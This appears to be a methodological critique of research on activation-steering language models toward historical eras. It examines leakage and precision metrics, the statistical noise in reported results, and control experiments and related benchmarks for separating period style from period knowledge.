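The clearest success for projection comes from the experiment in which Xenos and colleagues skewed their data towards one group of topics. The score there combines how well the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, on a scale from 0 to 2. With balanced data, the uncorrected vector scored 0.565. With the skewed data, the results were:

| Vector | Score |
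|---|---|
| No correction | 0.306 |
| Known topic direction deleted | 0.583 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, without topic labels | 0.543 |

Contrastive Covariance Steering is their own method. It looks for directions along which the target concept's activations spread widely while those of the other concepts do not. Let $S_c$ record how far the activations of concept $c$ lie from the average of all the concepts in each direction, and let $n$ be the number of other concepts. The method computes

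$$A = S_{\text{target}} - \frac{w}{n}\sum_{c \neq \text{target}} S_c,$$

where $w$ sets the penalty for directions that the other concepts share. It takes the top few directions of $A$ and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies within them. An and colleagues remove a subspace that they consider style, whereas this method keeps a subspace that should belong to the concept.

On the skewed data, projection reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and kept 88% of the score it reached on balanced data. So projection can work very well, even without labels for the unwanted feature. Some of the recovery might come from stronger steering, because deleting a direction with a cosine of 0.849 leaves only 53% of the vector's length, and rescaling nearly doubles what remains. Choosing the best strength for each vector, as Xenos and colleagues did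 in their main experiments, would largely correct for this.

But the test was easier than an era study. Its one known nuisance, the topic, had no special connection to the ten concepts, so the overlap was probably small and deleting the topic did little harm. Historical style involves many directions, which researchers have to estimate from imperfect sentences, and it overlaps with knowledge in words such as "phlogiston". The score is also easier to satisfy because it rewards text for containing a concept, whereas a model that stays within the knowledge of 1600 also has to leave out later ideas. Xenos and colleagues themselves cite two 2026 studies of overlapping behaviours, which found that making directions perpendicular doesn't guarantee independent behaviour.

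Their label-free method would have a further problem with eras, because it suppresses only what the target shares with the other classes. If the classes were Old, Middle and Early Modern English, it might remove a general impression of oldness. But it would keep spelling found only in Early Modern English, because that would look like part of the target concept. To remove that spelling too, the other classes would have to include modern knowledge written in Early Modern spelling, which hardly exists.

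## Testing whether knowledge and period limits survive

Only the model's answers can show whether the residual vector still limits it to a period, so An and colleagues asked the steered models questions and dated the things the models named.

### Three sets of questions

The Epistemic Cutoff Dataset contains requests for lists, such as famous philosophers, major inventions or ways of keeping time. The Causal Remodeling Dataset contains everyday problems, such as heating a house, preserving fish for the winter, crossing a river or sending a message from Beijing to London. An and colleagues intend this second set to test reasoning, but they score it like the lists, by dating the things named in each answer. A sensible answer to the message question, such as "more than a year", gets no credit because it names nothing to date.

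The Mismatch Entanglement Dataset uses requests that conflict with the vector. One question asks for today's main methods of treating disease, in "modern English prose", while the vector pushes the model towards the past. It isn't obvious what a good answer would be, because the user presumably wants to hear about antibiotics, but the scoring counts them as a leak from the future. A model that recommends bloodletting passes, although it has arguably ignored the question. Success shows that the vector can override a request, which is weaker than showing that the model reasons from period knowledge.

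The wording also differs between the two languages. Four of the five published English list questions are in the past tense ("What were major inventions?"), which hints at old answers. The Chinese versions lack this hint. The Chinese question about the dark night specifies that there is no lamp, so the model answer, an oil lamp, fits it less well.

### Two rates that can add up to one

For a target era $t$, the future leakage rate (FLR) is the share of named things that are later than the era. The precision rate (PR) is the share that date from the era or earlier:

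$$\text{FLR}(t) = \frac{\#\{e : \text{time}(e) > t\}}{\#\{e\}}, \qquad \text{PR}(t) = \frac{\#\{e : \text{time}(e) \le t\}}{\#\{e\}}$$

Here $e$ runs over the named things, and an external knowledge base supplies their dates.

Suppose a model steered to Early Modern English (1500–1700) names ten inventions. Seven existed by 1700 (the wheel, the plough, paper, gunpowder, the compass, the printing press and the telescope), and three came later (the steam locomotive, the telephone and the light bulb). FLR is therefore 0.3 and PR is 0.7. If every item has a date, each one is either later than the era or not, so the two rates must add up to 1 and PR adds no information beyond FLR.

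The published results include such cases. For a Gemma model steered with a charter vector, FLR was 0.186 and PR was 0.814. Both had a standard deviation of 0.116, as we'd expect if PR equalled 1 − FLR for every answer. The two rates add up to 1, within rounding, in ten of the 48 pairs outside the cross-lingual tests.

An and colleagues treat a higher PR as richer recall, but neither formula compares the output with a list of what the model should have named. A model that names only Plato has a PR of 1, and so does one that names forty philosophers from the right period.

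In other cases, FLR and PR sum to less than 1. With the charter vector, the Qwen base model had an FLR of 0.338 and a PR of 0.362 on the world-knowledge test, which leaves 0.300 unexplained. Some items may have had no date in the knowledge base because the model invented them or spelled them archaically, or some answers may have named no items.

Whole answers seem to be missing from the rates. All 16 sums for this test are within rounding of a multiple of 1/60. For example, 0.700 is 42/60 and 0.867 is 52/60. This would happen if each figure averaged 60 answers and an answer with nothing datable in it scored 0 on both rates. Answers with only a few undated items would usually break the pattern. An and colleagues don't report how many answers they scored or how they treated empty ones, so this explanation is a guess. If it's right, 18 of the 60 answers behind the 0.700 sum contributed nothing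 to either rate.

Such answers make FLR look better. Leaving them out would raise the charter vector's FLR from 0.338 to 0.483 and move it from third to last among the four kinds of era vector. In one cross-lingual test, the same model's best FLR was 0.168, but PR was only 0.275, so together they accounted for less than half of the total.

If the knowledge base recognises "clock" but not an Old English word for a timepiece, style removal could raise PR by removing the archaic spelling, without changing what the model treats as known.

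Even with complete dates, a model can score perfectly by naming only ancient things. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle would pass for every English era, and an unsteered model would probably name them too. A useful baseline would score the unsteered model's answers against each historical cutoff. An and colleagues report minimal leakage for a baseline they label "Modern State", but a model can name almost nothing later than the present.

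Checking dates also misses knowledge from the wrong place. Confucius counts as correct in an Old English answer, though it's very unlikely that anyone in England had heard of him. Date checks can also miss advice that depends on later knowledge but names nothing new. If a midwife says to wash your hands with soap so that the mother doesn't catch a fever, she mentions only old things, but the reasoning is from the nineteenth century.

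### What a convincing test needs

Six checks would rule out most of the other explanations for a good score:

| Check | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A measure of how archaic the output still is | Style survived the projection and keeps bringing in period content |
| Removal of a random subspace of equal size | Deleting any directions would have had the same effect |
| An equal dose of the non-style part | The residual vector works only because rescaling made it stronger |
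| A fluency score | The model names few modern things because it writes nonsense |
| Separate scores for each era | A gain in one era hides a loss in another |
| Questions with known answers | The model avoids the future by saying little, or by naming only ancient things |

An and colleagues report no results for the first four. They mention "stylistic precision" when describing a figure but don't define a measure of it. Their tables average three eras, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean (0.260 ± 0.319 in one case). If the FLRs for Old, Middle and Early Modern were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 before style removal and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0 afterwards, the average would be 0.3 both times, even though the Old vector had become much worse.

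For the first check, researchers could train a model to guess when a text was written. Underwood and colleagues did this with 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. They compare each answer with genuine passages of similar date and length, because the predictor also makes errors on real texts. Such a predictor can use content as well as style, since a passage about railways is unlikely to come from 1750. Replacing named things with placeholders before scoring would reduce this problem.

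The random subspace needs more care than it might seem. A few random directions hold so little of the era vector that removing them changes almost nothing. Style removal would look special by comparison even if it weren't. A harder control removes a random direction that overlaps with the era vector as much as the style subspace does. If style accounts for a share $p$ of the squared length of $v$, and $r$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$, one such direction is

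$$w = \sqrt{p}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sqrt{1-p}\;r.$$

Projecting out $w$ leaves a vector with the same length as the residual vector and the same angle to $v$, but $w$ is chosen without style data. If this vector scored as well as the residual vector, the result would provide little evidence about style.

Questions with known answers should cover both sides of the cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a suitable design in *A Language Model from 1913*, asking each model what each of a set of events from 1700 to 2025 was and when it happened. Correct answers count as knowledge for events before the model's cutoff and as leakage for later events.

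### Telling a model to forget

Prompting is the easiest way to hold a model to an earlier date, so it is the natural comparison for a steering vector. An and colleagues already had suitable prompts in the Era Charters, but their tables report scores only for steered models.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended on a given date. The average success rates for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B were:

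| Questions | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? (the sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | When are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? (2020) | 19.2% |

The Olympics took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2018. A model that answers "2021" reveals later knowledge without naming any later object, so FLR would not detect the failure. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions, at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3.

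Better prompts also help models keep to a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its year before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step instead reduced its accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events.

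These rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o scored 14.4% in the earlier study and 56.7% in this one with the basic prompt and the same looser measure, which only requires the answer to change. Asai and colleagues had kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

They also built a test from 900 historical events, after checking that the model could date each one. They then set a cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama-3.3-70B correctly said no in 72.0% of cases with the basic prompt and 89.5% with both recall steps. Checking the dates first is worth copying because it shows that a "no" doesn't come from simple ignorance of the event. But the right answer is always "no", so a model that gave that answer every time would score 100%. Adding events from before the cutoff would fix this.

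### Changing the model instead

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* compared prompting with fine-tuning on period prose, which changes the model's weights, for texts from 1905–1914. A date predictor estimated the date of each continuation of a period passage, and the researchers measured the divergence between these estimates and those for genuine passages, where 0 means the two distributions match. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty. It was 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples, and 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

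By this measure, the fine-tuned model was at least as good as one that had never read a modern text. Human readers were less convinced. The researchers chose topics that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which writers then often blamed on a fungus, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on passages about such topics. Experts judged 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, against 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for the untuned GPT-4o-mini. When other experts were asked to pick out the genuine passage from four, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The 80% figure is rough, because the experts found single answers difficult to judge and raters agreed on only 79% of them. Still, the two tests together suggest that matching a period's style is easier than matching its ideas.

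Models trained only on old text should be the strictest comparison, since they can't leak later facts that are absent from their training data. In practice, later material gets into that data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, but Luo and colleagues note that it can name the US president in 1936.

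*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) had a similar problem with Classical Chinese. The first version of its corpus dated books automatically by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model, supposedly limited to knowledge up to 1840, explained an old word for a train as "what is now called a train". FLR also depends on automatic dates, and An and colleagues don't name their knowledge base or report its error rate.

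After redating the books, Liu trained a new model and measured its surprise at the annals of the Qing dynasty, relative to a modern model's. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern models, the ratio stayed close to 1. But the rise began before 1840, because the court records that dominate the Qing part of the corpus end in 1820. Liu also found that some later material remained in the corpus. Even a model built from period texts has a blurred knowledge boundary, so it seems unreasonable to expect a sharp one from a steering vector.

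A model can be ignorant of the future and still be wrong about the past. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. When asked about a computer, the model described an enlarged right lung full of pus. They interpret this as a plausible Victorian chain of thought, from computation to vital statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that a small model produced rambling text in response to an unfamiliar word. FLR would either give this answer a perfect score or not score it.

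Their perplexity results show again why predicting old text isn't a test of period limits. On unseen Victorian prose, the model's perplexity was 37.59, against 68.83 for GPT-2. Mistral-7B, a larger modern model trained on plenty of text about telephones and aeroplanes, had the lowest of the three at 16.50.

It is also hard to attribute a difference between models to the cutoff alone. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that a period-only model also differs from a modern one in style, verbosity, capability and refusal rate. They recommend measuring these differences and testing the date limit in the complete system, including its prompts. The *talkie 13b* collection from talkie-lm partly addresses this by including a modern twin of the 1930 model with the same architecture and training compute. The twins still differ in style as well as knowledge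 because their training texts do.

### What Chronologic adds

Underwood and colleagues' benchmark, Chronologic, has 866 questions on the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Almost all the correct answers come from period texts, so a model can't do well by giving little information. For one question, the model must answer as an American encyclopedia of 1897 would have and give the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain (Duke of Anjou).

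Another 62 questions test whether a model recognises what it shouldn't know. One is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the point of view of a 1924 radio handbook. The right answer is "insufficient information", because these antennas didn't exist until the 1940s. A model that answers "compact size" has used later knowledge, but FLR wouldn't detect this because the answer mentions no later object.

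The questions also specify who is writing, for example a nationalist historian in India or a theosophical magazine in New York. To check that models use this information, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the wrong contexts. Its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing tasks and from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge questions. An era study could copy this control by scoring answers produced with the wrong era vector. If the Middle English vector did as well as the Early Modern one on Early Modern questions, the vectors would contain general information about the past but little about a specific period.

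Most usefully for separating style from cognition, Chronologic scores them separately. Date fidelity measures how well the apparent dates of a model's answers match the requested ones, and human authenticity measures how far the answers resemble human writing from the period. Both run from 0 to 100, like the scores for content:

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing tasks | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
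|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period questions | 62.7 | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Talkie 1930, instruction-tuned | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.5 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style far more convincing, but its knowledge score dropped. Talkie had good period style but gave poor answers, partly because it struggles to follow complicated instructions. When Underwood and colleagues instead compared the likelihoods that models assigned to right and wrong answers, Talkie's base version scored 44.0% on knowledge and inference, and its modern twin scored 34.1%.

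The table also updates the 2025 finding that prompting can't reproduce period style. GPT-4o, the model in that study, has a date fidelity of only 19.6 here, but GPT-6 Astra reaches 99.3 when given only a description of the context. For someone who only wants a convincing historical character, a strong model with a good prompt is now the leading method. Small open models like those in the era study remain much weaker, so steering might still help them.

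Style and substance aren't completely separate in Chronologic either. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 textbook, which calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's phrase, "primary driver". Only the older phrase implies a single cause. A date predictor would count this as a difference in style, but the two phrases also explain blood flow slightly differently.

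The benchmark can't test the existing era vectors directly, because the century it covers falls entirely within An and colleagues' Modern period for English. The same design could work for Early Modern English, since plenty of medical books, letters and sermons survive from that period. For Old English, researchers would have far fewer texts to take the answers from, and would need specialists to decide which other answers a writer of the time might have given.

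## What happened when style was removed from the era vectors

Removing the style directions had a small effect on average, and in most cases the models leaked slightly more of the future. An and colleagues steered four models with each of their four kinds of era vector, first using the full vector and then the residual vector. Across the 16 combinations, the average future leakage rate (FLR, lower is better) rose from 0.265 to 0.285, and the average precision rate (PR, higher is better) fell from 0.682 to 0.671.

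### The scores before and after

Each entry gives the score with the full vector and then with the residual vector. "Mixed" vectors combine the charter answers with real period texts.

| Model | Rate | Charter | Mixed | Spline on charter | Spline on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | FLR | 0.290 → 0.299 | 0.390 → 0.381 | 0.238 → 0.208 | 0.193 → 0.169 |
| | PR | 0.676 → 0.659 | 0.568 → 0.577 | 0.620 → 0.650 | 0.707 → 0.747 |
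| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | FLR | 0.335 → 0.324 | 0.264 → 0.279 | 0.385 → 0.417 | 0.384 → 0.345 |
| | PR | 0.607 → 0.651 | 0.736 → 0.721 | 0.473 → 0.558 | 0.599 → 0.580 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FLR | 0.140 → 0.156 | 0.285 → 0.290 | 0.244 → 0.321 | 0.193 → 0.216 |
| | PR | 0.760 → 0.744 | 0.682 → 0.676 | 0.748 → 0.671 | 0.665 → 0.668 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | FLR | 0.186 → 0.245 | 0.211 → 0.312 | 0.221 → 0.242 | 0.276 → 0.359 |
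| | PR | 0.814 → 0.755 | 0.789 → 0.688 | 0.771 → 0.758 | 0.691 → 0.640 |

An and colleagues emphasise most the result for the Qwen base model with the spline fitted to mixed points (top right of the table), where leakage fell from 0.193 to 0.169 and precision rose from 0.707 to 0.747. But across all 16 combinations, leakage rose by 0.02 on average. It rose in 11 of them, and precision fell in ten.

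In Gemma, leakage rose with every kind of vector, at worst from 0.211 to 0.312. Gemma accounts for about 80% of the net increase, and without it the average rise would be 0.005. Leakage also rose with all four vectors in Llama, though only one increase was larger than 0.023. Changes in the two Qwen models were mixed and averaged close to zero. Only one of the Qwen models is an instruct model, so instruction training doesn't seem to explain why Gemma and Llama did worse.

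These scores can't come from the world-knowledge questions, where the Qwen base model had an FLR of 0.260 with the same full vector, so they probably come from the mismatch questions. The mismatch questions include an instruction to answer in modern English or modern Chinese, which makes the wording more modern with either vector. The full and residual vectors may therefore have produced more similar answers than they would with a neutral prompt.

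### How much of this is noise?

The standard deviations of the leakage rates run from 0.09 to 0.32, while most of the changes are below 0.04. This comparison somewhat overstates the noise in the changes, because a standard deviation describes how much single answers differ from one another, and an average over many answers varies less. How much less depends on the number of answers, which An and colleagues don't report.

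As in the world-knowledge test, the sums of FLR and PR give a clue. All 32 are within rounding of a multiple of 1/120, which would fit 120 answers per figure, 40 for each era, with empty answers scoring 0 on both rates. With $n$ answers per vector, and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ before and after style removal, the standard error of the change is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

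For the Qwen base model with the spline on mixed points, leakage fell by 0.024, with a standard error of 0.025 (from standard deviations of 0.199 and 0.191). Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about a third of the time. Each vector would need around 530 answers for a change this small to be two standard errors from zero.

In Gemma, by contrast, leakage rose by 0.101 with the mixed vector, about 4.5 times the standard error of 0.022. Four of the 16 changes exceed two standard errors, compared with about one expected by chance. All four are increases in leakage, three in Gemma and one in Llama.

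This calculation assumes 120 independent answers, and that number is a guess. If many of the answers were near-repeats, and together they carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, only Gemma's largest increase would still pass. But the models presumably answered the same questions with both vectors, so comparing scores question by question could be more precise. No one can check this unless An and colleagues publish the individual scores.

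The count of 11 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixteen coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about 10% of the time, and the 16 combinations aren't independent, because the splines use the same charter and mixed vectors as the other two methods. For comparison, Underwood and colleagues report that two models' writing scores on their historical benchmark must differ by about 11 points out of 100 before we can be confident that human readers prefer the higher-scoring model's answers.

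Empty answers also make the count less reliable. In the Qwen instruct model, with the spline on charter points, leakage rose from 0.385 to 0.417 and precision rose from 0.473 to 0.558, so more of the answers apparently named something datable. Dividing FLR by the sum of the two rates gives a rough leakage rate without the empty answers, which fell here from 0.45 to 0.43. With this correction applied to every combination, leakage rose in ten instead of 11, by 0.017 on average. Underwood and colleagues avoid one version of this problem by excluding answers of fewer than six words from their authenticity score.

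So the improvement in the Qwen base model could easily be chance, while the deterioration in Gemma probably isn't. In no combination did the limits of the period collapse once the style was gone, although we can't tell how much of the steering effect survived without knowing how the unsteered model scores on the same questions:

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\text{FLR}_{\text{unsteered}} - \text{FLR}_{\text{residual}}}{\text{FLR}_{\text{unsteered}} - \text{FLR}_{\text{full}}}$$

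The overall average FLR was 0.265 with the full vectors and 0.285 after style removal. If the unsteered models had an FLR of 0.60, 94% of the reduction in leakage would remain after style removal. If they had an FLR of 0.30, only 43% would remain, and the full vectors would have reduced leakage very little. An unsteered FLR as low as 0.30 is conceivable, because one of the questions asks which painting materials people use today, and an ordinary modern answer might well list charcoal, chalk and ink, all of which are ancient.

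### Did the splines protect the knowledge?

An and colleagues conclude from these tables that spline vectors, which are taken from a smooth curve through the eras, separate knowledge from style most reliably. The numbers don't support this very well. The average absolute change in leakage rate was 0.041 with the spline vectors and 0.028 with the other two kinds, so the spline vectors were less stable.

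The paper cites Llama's precision as an example of stability because it barely changed with the spline on mixed points (0.665 to 0.668). But leakage rose from 0.193 to 0.216 with the same vector, and the other spline vector produced Llama's largest change in both rates.

The spline on mixed points gave the Qwen base model its lowest leakage after style removal. It had also given the lowest leakage before, so it may just have been a better vector in that model from the start. The lowest leakage in the table after style removal, 0.156, comes from a plain charter vector in Llama, with a precision of 0.744, almost the same as the highlighted Qwen result.

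### The split by era

The averages obscure a difference between periods. An and colleagues report that removing style "notably" increased leakage for the Old period, which ends in 1150 for English and in the third century for Chinese. Leakage held steady or fell for the Middle and Early Modern periods.

This split appears only as arrows in a figure, with no numbers for any single period, so we don't know how large the increase was. The figure covers the Qwen base model with the spline on mixed points, where average leakage fell by 0.024, so the changes in the three periods must add up to about −0.072. If leakage in the Old period rose by 0.10, for example, it must have fallen by a total of 0.172 in the other two. I wouldn't expect such a large improvement from deleting part of a vector, but rescaling the residual vector to full strength might account for it.

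The scoring could also produce such a split by itself, because the cutoff is strictest for the Old period. Suppose a model with the full vector names the wheel, the plough, the boat and the telephone, which gives an FLR of 0.25 in every period. With the residual vector, it adds spectacles, which first appeared in Italy in the late thirteenth century. Two of the five things now postdate the Old English period, so its FLR rises to 0.40. Only the telephone postdates the Middle and Early Modern English periods, so their FLR falls to 0.20. Researchers could check for this effect by also counting, in every period, only the things that date from after 1700.

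### Two readings that pull apart

An and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. In an appendix, they write that the curve through the eras captures something stable that "enforces epistemic boundaries even without stylistic cues". In the limitations section, they write that current models' representation of "when" is "inextricably bound" to "how", and that neutralising the archaic style often weakens the limits of the period.

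The main text suggests, as a compromise, that style and cognition are inseparable for the distant past but separable for later periods. This would fit the split by era, but it doesn't explain Gemma, where average leakage across the three periods rose with every vector. The limitations section also drops the restriction to the distant past. The first reading rests mainly on one model and one kind of vector, whose improvement is within the noise, and the second generalizes from a pattern that the two Qwen models don't show on average.

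The claim that the limits persist without style also needs evidence that the style was gone. An experiment on old weather reports illustrates how easily a cue can survive an attempt to remove it. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six language models 702 quotations, mostly German, from sources dated between 1500 and 2000, and asked them to estimate how warm the month had been on a scale from −3 to +3. All six guessed too cold on average before 1800 and too warm afterwards.

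To find out whether the models were reacting to dates in the text, Creanga and Dinu replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, deleted phrases such as "Anno Domini", and retested four of the models. The trend barely changed. They take this as a sign that the models apply a present-day assumption to the text rather than working out its date. But a fixed assumption wouldn't by itself produce a shift from too cold to too warm as the centuries pass. Something in the text must still have varied with its date. The old spelling remained ("schney" for "Schnee", snow), and so did the names, because the software for finding them had mistaken "Anno Domini" for a person.

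The projection in the era study similarly removes the strongest style directions but leaves the weaker ones. If the weaker directions were enough to signal to the model that it was writing in 1600, the remaining style would cause the limits to persist.

A stable score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, and added random directions at right angles to each. Across ten random directions per trait, the trait scores shifted by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Evidently, many changes to a steering vector make little difference to what the model writes. Their random directions had a length of 1, which may be a minor change to a much longer vector, so we can't infer from this result how harmless a larger edit would be. Still, the Qwen base model's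 leakage moved by 0.009 after style removal with both the charter and the mixed vectors, possibly because the projection mostly removed components that had little effect on the later layers.

### Why the Old period might differ

If the increase in the Old period is real and not an effect of the strict cutoff, it has at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions for English and Chinese. The figure shows each language in a separate panel, but An and colleagues describe a single pattern and don't say whether it was equally strong in both.

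Their own explanation is that knowledge may be tied to register. A model learns Old English from texts that never mention a telephone, so the language itself may rule out telephones. Luo and colleagues note that in historical text, vocabulary, style, social values and knowledge of the world all shift at once. A single word can carry both style and knowledge. They used words whose meaning changed during industrialisation to probe a model trained only on old text, and it could produce both the earlier senses and the industrial ones.

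It's less obvious why the tie should be stronger for the Old period. Models are also trained on modern books about Anglo-Saxon England, which describe the period in plain modern English, so they should be able to learn its limits without its language. Perhaps the old language differs so much from the modern one that it dominates the vector. If so, leakage should rise in both English and Chinese.

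A model that answers in Old English may leave out the telephone only because Old English has no word for it. When the style is removed, the model can answer in modern English and mentions the telephone again. In that case, the full vector limited only what the model could easily write, not what it treated as known.

For example, in *AI-Driven Generation of Old English*, Salazar Alva, Núñez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters to translate modern English into Old English. One of its outputs comes with an English version about someone "trained on present and future tense data". The Old English means roughly "if you are taught in the present time and in the future" and has no word for data. A check that dates the things named in the answer would find an anachronism in the English but none in the Old English.

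The barrier isn't complete, since experts found modern dates and technologies in some of the system's output. But if this explanation is right, the increase should occur mainly in English, because Classical Chinese stayed in use long enough to gain words for modern things.

A cruder version of this explanation is that the full vector produces gibberish, which contains nothing datable and so can't leak. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model that Salazar Alva and colleagues used sometimes repeated "fræolice" or copied the English sentence without translating it. The published rates limit how much this could explain. For the Qwen base model with the spline on mixed points, FLR and PR add up to 0.900 before style removal and 0.916 after. If there were 120 answers, only about two more of them named something datable after style removal. Two answers out of 40 could raise leakage in the Old period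 by at most 0.05, unless the other periods gained empty answers at the same time. In Gemma, the two rates add up to 1 both before and after with the charter and mixed vectors, so empty answers can't explain the increases there.

Most of the published Old Chinese style sentences quote a classic, so projecting out the resulting directions may have weakened the model's tendency to name classical authors. This would raise FLR even if the model named no one new. For example, an answer that names four classical philosophers and one modern one has an FLR of 0.20. Without two of the classical ones, its FLR would be 0.33.

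The published Old English sentences keep their meaning much better, so this explanation predicts a larger increase in Chinese.

Old English may have too little surviving text to produce a reliable vector. Salazar Alva and colleagues put its complete written record at about 3 million words in some 3,000 texts, which is probably a small fraction of what a model is trained on in any major modern language. If a vector built from so little text mostly captures surface wording, the projection would remove most of the vector, and the rescaling would magnify the estimation error in what remained.

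The translation results suggest that the charter vectors would be affected most. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, the untuned Llama model scored about 26 when translating into Old English and 48 when translating out of it. It could read the language better than it could write it, and the charter vectors come from the model's own writing, whereas the mixed vectors also use real texts. Far more Classical Chinese survives than Old English, so this explanation also predicts an increase mainly in English. If the scores combine both languages, it might also help explain why the Qwen models held up better than Gemma and Llama, since Qwen's Chinese developers probably trained it on more Chinese text.

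Reporting English and Chinese separately would therefore help narrow down the cause with no extra work. A large increase only in Chinese would suggest that the style sentences are responsible, while a large increase only in English would suggest missing words or too little text.

### The controls that would decide

The most useful control would take the writing out of the test. Researchers could ask a question in modern English, such as how to send a message to a distant town, and prepare two short answers in equally plain wording: "Send a rider with a letter" and "Send an email to them". They would then compute how likely the steered model finds each answer, much as Underwood and colleagues do when they score open-weight models by likelihood. The quantity of interest is

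$$D = \log P(\text{period answer}) - \log P(\text{modern answer}).$$

A vector that pushes towards Old English makes both answers less likely, but much of that effect should cancel in the difference. If $D$ is clearly higher with the full vector than with the residual vector, then removing style weakened the preference for the period answer. Difficulty finding words can't be the reason, because the model didn't have to produce any.

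Two further controls would separate the remaining explanations. One is to estimate the style subspace again from sentences that specialists have translated and checked for meaning. The other is to remove a random direction that overlaps with the era vector as much as the style subspace does. The four explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Explanation | Does the loss appear with fixed modern answers? | Does it remain with better style sentences? | Does random removal cause a similar loss? |
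|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tied to register | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing words | No | Yes, in written answers | No |
| Style sentences removed content | Yes | No | No |
| Too little text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real results would probably be messier, since several explanations can be true at once. For instance, a sparse vector built from few texts could also contain knowledge tied to the register.

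Researchers could test the last explanation by changing the amount of text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* suggests fine-tuning models with and without a particular group of writers to see what their works contribute. The same comparison would work for Old English, and a model that knows the language much better already exists, because fine-tuning raised the translation score of Salazar Alva and colleagues' model from 26 to 65. If the increase in leakage disappeared in that model, the shortage of text would be the likely cause. An easier experiment would be to build the Early Modern vector from only a few pages and see whether it behaves more like the Old English one.

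It would also help to plant a surface feature unrelated to history, as Xenos and colleagues did with topics, and test the projection on it. Researchers could have the model write all its period answers as numbered lists, find the list direction from separate examples, and project it out. Leakage should then return to its level without the lists. If it were higher, the projection would be damaging period knowledge even when the style was unrelated to the period.

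Gemma with the mixed vector is the natural place to start because its increase of 0.101 is the largest in the table. With 40 answers per period, an increase in the Old period alone would have to reach about 0.08 to exceed two standard errors, so even this combination would be worth testing with several times as many questions.

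## What other experiments show about surface form and knowledge

In the era study, wording, subject matter and date changed together, so even a clear change in leakage could have had several explanations. Simpler material lets researchers vary one of these at a time. They have removed information about a question's language from a model's activations, changed the date represented inside a model without using old words, and trained models on old words alone.

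### Removing the language of a question

Translating a math problem from English into Swahili doesn't change its answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *When Less Language is More* to study whether language models keep reasoning separate from language.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of the prompts for each of 11 languages. The differences between 11 averages span at most ten directions, and they used singular value decomposition to find the language directions among them. They then projected these directions out of the activations, fully or partly, whereas An and colleagues projected style out of a steering vector. Zhao and colleagues edited the activations only at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still get information about the language from earlier tokens through attention.

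The more of the language part Zhao and colleagues removed, the more often models answered in English, whatever the language of the question. Removing it in the upper layers made models answer in the question's language much less often, presumably because these layers determine the words. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore removed it in middle layers and put it back in higher ones.

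They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and the range of gains across all ten models:

| Test | Before | After | Gains in the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (11 languages) | 69.8% | 70.8% | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| Commonsense (5 languages) | 68.1% | 74.0% | 1.0 to 5.9 points |
| General knowledge (8 languages) | 61.3% | 63.9% | 0.5 to 4.0 points |

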